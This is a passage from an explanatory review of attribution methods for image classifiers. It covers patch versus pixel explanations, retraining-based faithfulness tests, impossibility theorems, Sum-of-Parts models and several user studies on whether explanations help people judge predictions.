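| Adding one patch to an otherwise hidden picture | Patches | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | 0.23 |

Their conclusion that methods based on removal are much more faithful than pixel scores is too broad. The test removed whole patches, and the program first averaged the pixel scores within each patch, so a pixel map got no credit for finding the right part of a patch. The test shows that Shapley values ranked 25 patches better than the averaged pixel scores did, which is unsurprising because the method and the test both hide the same patches. Even so, LRP did slightly better than removing patches one at a time, and needed only one backward pass.

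### Retraining the network

Some researchers retrain the network on the altered pictures so that it learns to handle the gaps. In the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removing the pixels that a good explanation marks as important leaves the new network little to learn from. Hartley and colleagues used this kind of test on SWAG. In the original 2019 ROAR experiments, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

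Cai and colleagues attribute much of this to pixels with negative scores, which stay in the picture because the program removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Pixels with negative scores can still show the object. Suppose a network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, are 1 for "dog" and 0 for "wolf", which gives "dog" a probability of 0.73. If fur adds 0.5 to the raw score for "dog" and 2 to the one for "wolf", the probability of "dog" falls to 0.38. The fur therefore gets a negative score for "dog", although it suggests a dog. A new network can learn to use the fur once the stronger evidence is gone.

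They propose keeping the highest-scored pixels instead and checking how well a network can learn from them. A reduced version retrains only the final layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training time, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. In small experiments, integrated gradients ranked first, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory. This agreement only weakly supports the new test, because the theory might be wrong about which method is best.

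One ImageNet experiment measured the gap in accuracy between removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant pixels first. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 with a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with Swin, a vision transformer. A smoothed version scored about 30 with both models.

Gevaert and colleagues raise a more basic objection to ROAR. The retrained network can use parts of the picture that the original ignored, so the test measures which pixels contain useful information, not which ones the original network used. The shape and position of the removed areas may also reveal the class.

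### Pictures with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating images whose parts they can remove cleanly. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial birds built from separate parts. A program can redraw a bird without its beak, instead of covering the beak with a grey square, and compare the change in the classifier's output with the beak's importance score in the explanation.

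This gives a reliable answer for each part, and parts are closer than pixels to how people think about birds. But people still chose the beak as a unit, and removing all of it would not show whether a classifier relied only on the tip. Gevaert and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers paste objects into background scenes and train one classifier to recognise the object and another to recognise the scene. The correct explanation should differ between the two classifiers. This tests whether a method can distinguish object from background, but not whether it can locate the evidence within the object.

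### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several proofs show that some questions people try to answer with attribution scores cannot be answered that way. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods with two properties. The first is completeness, and the second is that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

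The proof concerns how a model's output changes as an input varies within a limited range around its current value. For any such behaviour and any score, some sufficiently flexible model has both. For example, two classifiers' outputs might each depend on a single pixel, whose brightness is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Classifier C's output rises steadily from 0.1 at the baseline to 0.5 at the photograph's brightness, and keeps rising. Classifier D's output rises from 0.1 at the baseline to 0.7 at a brightness of 0.3, then falls to 0.5 at the photograph's brightness and keeps falling. The pixel's score is 0.4 for both, but brightening it slightly from its value in the photograph raises C's output and lowers D's.

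Suppose a user tries to tell from the scores alone which of two behaviours a model has. If the user correctly identifies models with one behaviour at least 80% of the time, the theorem implies that the success rate is at most 20% for some models with the other. In general, the two worst-case success rates add up to at most 100%, which is no better than guessing.

Despite the theorem, the score of 0.4 is correct, because turning the pixel black does lower both outputs by 0.4. The mistake is using a score based on a distant baseline to predict the effect of a smaller change. The proof requires inputs that can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover a patch that is either visible or hidden. The theorem would apply if someone used the patch's score to predict the effect of making the dog's head slightly darker.

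There are other exceptions. All of these methods describe a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently tiny changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that a user can always test a model directly if its output can't change too abruptly. In their example, it takes about 20,000 calls to the model to find out, with a success rate above 90%, whether changing a watermark's ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula requires only five calls for a single pixel, but the number grows quickly with more pixels because they can change in many combinations. Testing only what happens when the whole watermark is removed as one patch takes two calls.

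In experiments on three collections of small images, every method was close to chance at predicting the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. This included the plain gradient and LIME, which both sometimes did much better on tabular data. The experiments did not test whether patch scores predict the effect of removing patches.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with every model that would give the observed prediction and keep those that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this reduces the number of ways the models can label some other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its gradients and curvature are known to be small. Shapley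 values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

These proofs cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work. They note that networks trained to resist small changes to their input often have gradient maps that people find clearer. If their results extend to images, a smoother network could have explanations that are both more readable and more informative.

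Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit for correlated inputs. A ranking of such inputs cannot match each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties all at once. If two inputs carry the same information, the model may rely more on the first after one training run and more on the second after another. Averaging over many trained models makes the scores stable, but the two inputs then tie.

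Their result concerns average importance across a whole dataset, mostly with tabular data, so it doesn't apply directly to one photograph. But neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, and putting them in one patch deliberately ties them together in a similar way. This loses little if the pixels are interchangeable, but it loses important information if the network uses one and not the other.

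### Models that predict from groups

Another approach builds the explanation into the model. If the prediction is a sum of contributions from groups of patches, the contributions describe it exactly, with no surrogate to fit and no random copies. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, convert an existing network into such a model:

1. A trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing about 20% of the picture's patches. Groups can overlap.
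2. The original network, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group with the rest of the picture hidden.
3. Another trained component gives each group a weight, and many of the weights are zero.
4. The model adds up the weighted predictions.

In symbols,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x)$$

where $h$ is the original network, $g_i \odot x$ is the picture with only group $i$ visible, and $c_i$ is the group's weight. If one group gives "dog" a raw score of 6 with a weight of 0.7 and another gives it 2 with a weight of 0.3, they contribute 4.2 and 0.6 to a total of 4.8.

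You et al. prove that groups are necessary when features work together. For example, the product of two binary features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Separate scores for the two features would both have to be 0, because neither feature does anything alone, but they would also have to add up to 1. Whatever the scores, the errors over all combinations of the features add up to at least 1. A single score for the pair gives no error. More generally, a target made of $m$ such products needs at most $m$ groups, if they are the right ones.

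The table shows the error rates on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects.

| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 9.7% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% |
| Original network shown only the top 20% by SHAP | 30.6% |
| Original network shown only the top 20% by LIME | 32.7% |
| BagNet, which adds up predictions from fixed patches | 50.1% |
| FRESH, which predicts from one selected subset | 53.7% |

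Sum-of-Parts did best among the models that explain their own predictions, but it still made almost three times as many errors as the original network. It also runs the network 20 times per picture, once for each group, although using five groups was nearly as accurate. Some of the accuracy may be lost because the pictures given to the original network are missing 80% of their content.

The component that selects the groups could classify the object itself and encode the answer in the groups' shapes. You and colleagues tested for this by training a separate network to guess the class from the shapes alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for regions chosen by one of the gradient methods. This makes it less likely that the shapes reveal the class, but it doesn't explain why the component chose those groups.

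The sum is exact only for the new model. The original may combine evidence across the whole picture in ways that the groups can't reproduce. The prediction within each group also remains unexplained. With either classifier A or B as the original network, a group containing the dog's whole head would make the same contribution, so nobody could tell from it whether the ears or the nose had mattered.

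## Do people understand models better through patches?

Most of the tests described so far had no human participants. Researchers who do involve people measure which explanation they like best, whether they can predict what the model will do, or whether they notice a wrong prediction or a fault in the model. An explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another. For example, people may like a neat outline of a dog even if it doesn't help them notice that the classifier has picked the wrong breed.

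### The wolf and the husky

The best-known evidence that patches reveal faults comes from an experiment Ribeiro and colleagues published with LIME in 2016. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

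The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's patches and answered again. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

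| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers had planted the fault, so they could check the students' answers against it instead of relying on their opinion of the explanations. But no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. No students saw a pixel map either, and high-scored pixels scattered over the snow might have worked just as well. The fault was also easy to show with patches, because snow fills large connected areas and is obviously not part of a wolf.

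The same paper describes a better-controlled experiment with text, in which crowd workers chose between two classifiers of religious writing. One had an accuracy of 94.0% on the original test but 57.3% on new websites, while the other had 88.6% and 69.0%. Separate groups of 100 saw explanations from LIME or from a simpler method that removed words greedily. Both methods helped people choose the classifier that did better on new websites, and LIME helped more. But all the explanations used words as units, so the experiment compared scoring methods rather than units.

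#### Did the snow get the right score?

Sokol and Flach doubt the explanations that the students saw. If LIME hid the snow by filling it with the snow's mean colour, which is off-white, the picture would hardly change and the snow would get too low a score.

This objection may not apply to the experiment, because the 2016 paper describes hidden patches as greyed out. Sokol and Flach based it on tests with a different classifier, Inception v3, and did not rerun the wolf classifier. If the experiment did use mean colours, the error would have made snow look less important than it was. That could have hidden the fault from the students, yet 25 of them named it. The evidence that the classifier relied on snow came from its predictions on the 60 extra pictures, not from LIME.

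If filling patches with mean colours had pushed every score close to zero, chance would have decided which patches LIME highlighted, and in a snowy picture many of those would show snow anyway. This possibility matters more when someone uses the same fill to look for an unknown fault, because a low score could wrongly suggest that the snow is harmless.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

Knab and colleagues surveyed 87 people about DSEG-LIME, which gets object-shaped patches from Segment Anything. The participants were 59 crowd workers and 28 people close to the research group. For each of 20 pictures, they saw the original, the classifier's prediction and five LIME explanations that differed only in the source of their patches. They ranked the explanations from 1 (least effective) to 5 by how well each explained the predicted class.

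| Source of patches | Average score | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 4.16 | 60% |
| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 15% |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 9% |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 12% |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 5% |

These scores are average positions in a ranking, though the paper calls them ratings. The five averages add up to 15, as they must if everyone used each number from 1 to 5 once. Segment Anything's average of 4.16 shows that people usually preferred its patches to the other four, but not that they thought the explanations were good.

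The survey isolates the effect of the patches well, but it measures intuitive appeal. Participants did not have to predict anything about the classifier, and no answer was right or wrong. If the label is "airplane", the natural choice is the explanation that shows a cleanly outlined airplane. A program that drew that outline from the label alone, without running the classifier, would probably do just as well. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

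*LIMEcraft* reports a smaller survey in which 20 people inspected Inception v3 on five pictures, using both standard LIME and a tool for drawing their own patches. The more familiar they were with LIME, the lower they rated its automatic patches. Experience may make people more critical of badly drawn outlines, but these ratings don't show whether better outlines led anyone to a better conclusion about the model.

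#### MorphoSHAP's user study

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP, which scores nested shapes, by giving 43 people two tasks. Each person worked through 20 ImageNet pictures. In the first task, they saw a heat map next to a copy of the picture that showed only the highest-scored area, which was the same size for every method. They then chose the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". In the second task, they saw the whole picture, its correct label and heat maps from four methods, and picked the one or two maps they found clearest and most accurate.

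| Method | Object named correctly | Chosen as the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| SHAP's rectangles | 81.6% | not reported |

People named the most objects with GradCAM's maps, though they seldom preferred them. GradCAM's lead over MorphoSHAP could easily be chance, since each method received only 200 to 250 answers. Still, people preferred MorphoSHAP four times as often as GradCAM, and it gave them no measurable advantage in recognising the object.

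The paper concludes that its shapes significantly improved recognition, but the reported statistical test shows only that accuracy differed between at least two of the four methods. The paper also concludes that MorphoSHAP required the least mental effort, because its median response time was 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

Prabhakaran and colleagues call the first task "forward simulation", which means predicting a model's output. However, participants named the object in the picture, which may differ from the classifier's choice. People would therefore do badly with a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the background. The study also doesn't compare shapes with single-pixel scores, because GradCAM's maps are coarse.

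### Judging whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to judge whether a ResNet-34's predictions were correct. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted class and the network's confidence. Separate groups also saw one of the following:

- a GradCAM map
- an extremal perturbation, the smooth mask developed by Fong and colleagues
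- the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class
- a map of the most eye-catching object, from a program that doesn't use the classifier at all

Each participant judged 30 pictures, either from all of ImageNet or only of dogs. About a third of the predictions were right. The rest were wrong, about half of them because the researchers had added adversarial noise.

| Shown with the confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
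|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. An object map with no information about the classifier was about as useful as a real explanation. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbations or similar pictures than with the confidence score alone. Someone who rejected every prediction would have scored about 67%, better than any group of people tested on dog breeds.

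Maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest to match the usual mix of easy and hard cases. On ImageNet, people with a map then reached up to 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for people with only the confidence score and 80.8% for a program that accepted every prediction above a fixed confidence. On dog pictures, the program reached 81.1% and did better than people with the score alone or with any of the maps, because most participants knew too little about dog breeds.

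Nguyen and colleagues also planned to test maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot because they were too noisy to be useful. This suggests that lay people find raw pixel maps hard to use, but the main experiment did not test those maps, and smoothing might have made them more useful.

A map that locates the object well does not necessarily help people more. For GradCAM and extremal perturbations, the correlation between how well a map matched a box around the object and how often people correctly judged the prediction was at most 0.22. Tests that score maps on plausibility are therefore a poor guide to whether people can use the maps.

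#### HIVE

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 50 crowd workers each. They tested GradCAM and three networks designed to be easier to explain. One, BagNet, adds up evidence from small areas of the picture. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of the picture with prototypes, which are patches taken from training pictures. In one task, people saw a single prediction and its explanation, without the class name, and judged whether the prediction was correct.

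| Method and pictures | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

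In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With GradCAM on birds, people succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong. With BagNet, they succeeded 45.6% and 32.0% of the time, respectively.

When an explanation matches part of an image to a patch from a training picture, a person may recognise both patches and still not know why the network matched them. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's ratings of the same pairs of patches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE had to give overly fine ratings of vague qualities and did not see the prototypes' activation values. The results for these two networks may therefore understate how useful their full explanations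 are.

### Predicting what the model will do

Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four classes the network had predicted. With BagNet, people only had to find the reddest of four maps, because BagNet always predicts the class with the highest total on its map. On birds, they chose correctly 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. BagNet's maps show exactly how it reaches its prediction, but the maps for its leading classes looked too similar for people to tell apart. People did better with GradCAM, at 69.2% and 53.6%, but the GradCAM maps came from a different network, so the gap doesn't show which units are easier to read.

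Other researchers ask people to predict a model's outputs for new pictures. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures, after seeing 12 examples for each. They earned an extra 50 pence for each correct answer.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) also used wolves and huskies, but added a control that the 2016 study lacked, an explanation that contained no information. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the classifier was wrong on half of the test pictures, so people could not succeed just by naming the animal. Kim and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that automatic scores poorly predict how well people do with an explanation.

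*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) comes closer to comparing patches with finer maps. One group saw a diagram of several sets of patches, another saw GradCAM maps, and a third saw maps from I-GOS, which uses gradients to search for a mask. All three groups then predicted which of two new sets of patches would produce higher confidence in the classifier's output. The question was about patches, which favours the first group, and the three methods differ in much more than their units.

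None of these studies compares patches with pixels while keeping the scoring method fixed. Knab and colleagues did keep it fixed, but they compared patches with other patches and measured only preference. Researchers could adapt the design of *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), in which 200 participants from 21 countries saw maps from a standard method with or without one correction. Participants had to identify the object each map was meant to show, without seeing its text prompt, and rated their confidence before learning the answer.

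A similar experiment could vary only the units. The formula that Pihlgren and Främling used to spread patch scores over pixels produces both kinds of map from the same classifier calls. One group would see the patch map and another the pixel map, and both would predict the classifier's output for new altered copies. Because the two maps contain the same measurements, any difference in accuracy would come from how people read them. To test whether real pixel detail helps, researchers could show one group integrated gradients and another the same scores summed within patches.

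The questions would have to include changes inside a patch, such as a hat that covers the dog's ears. People can't predict from patch scores alone that the hat would affect the earlier classifier A, which relies on the ears, but not B, which relies on the nose.

### Neat patches and wrong predictions

A sensible-looking patch can make a wrong prediction more convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues ran Inception on a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network assigned a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar" and 0.24 to "acoustic guitar", and LIME's patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard. The researchers wrote that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even if its top prediction is wrong, because the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That may justify trusting the classifier in general, but it doesn't justify accepting this prediction, since both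 kinds of guitar have a fretboard.

The students in the wolf study lost trust because the highlighted snow obviously had nothing to do with the animal. There is no such warning sign when the classifier uses the right object but gives it the wrong name. Nguyen and colleagues found that on adversarial pictures of dogs, people who saw an explanation tended to agree with the wrong prediction more often than people who saw only the confidence score. They noted that the maps often marked a broad area of the dog's body without singling out a feature that might explain the choice of breed.

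Patches drawn around whole objects could make people more likely to accept a wrong prediction, because a single patch covering the dog looks equally convincing for every breed. Neither Knab and colleagues nor Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether their explanations had this effect. A user can reduce the risk by also asking for an explanation of the model's second choice. If the same dog-shaped patch scores highest for both breeds, it gives no reason to prefer one. Dividing the dog into parts might then reveal a difference, although results from HIVE's four-way task suggest that people often struggle to compare explanations even side by side.

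People may also value explanations more than their performance justifies. Participants in HIVE said they would choose a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. That average fell to 3.5 when they learned how many answers they had got right.
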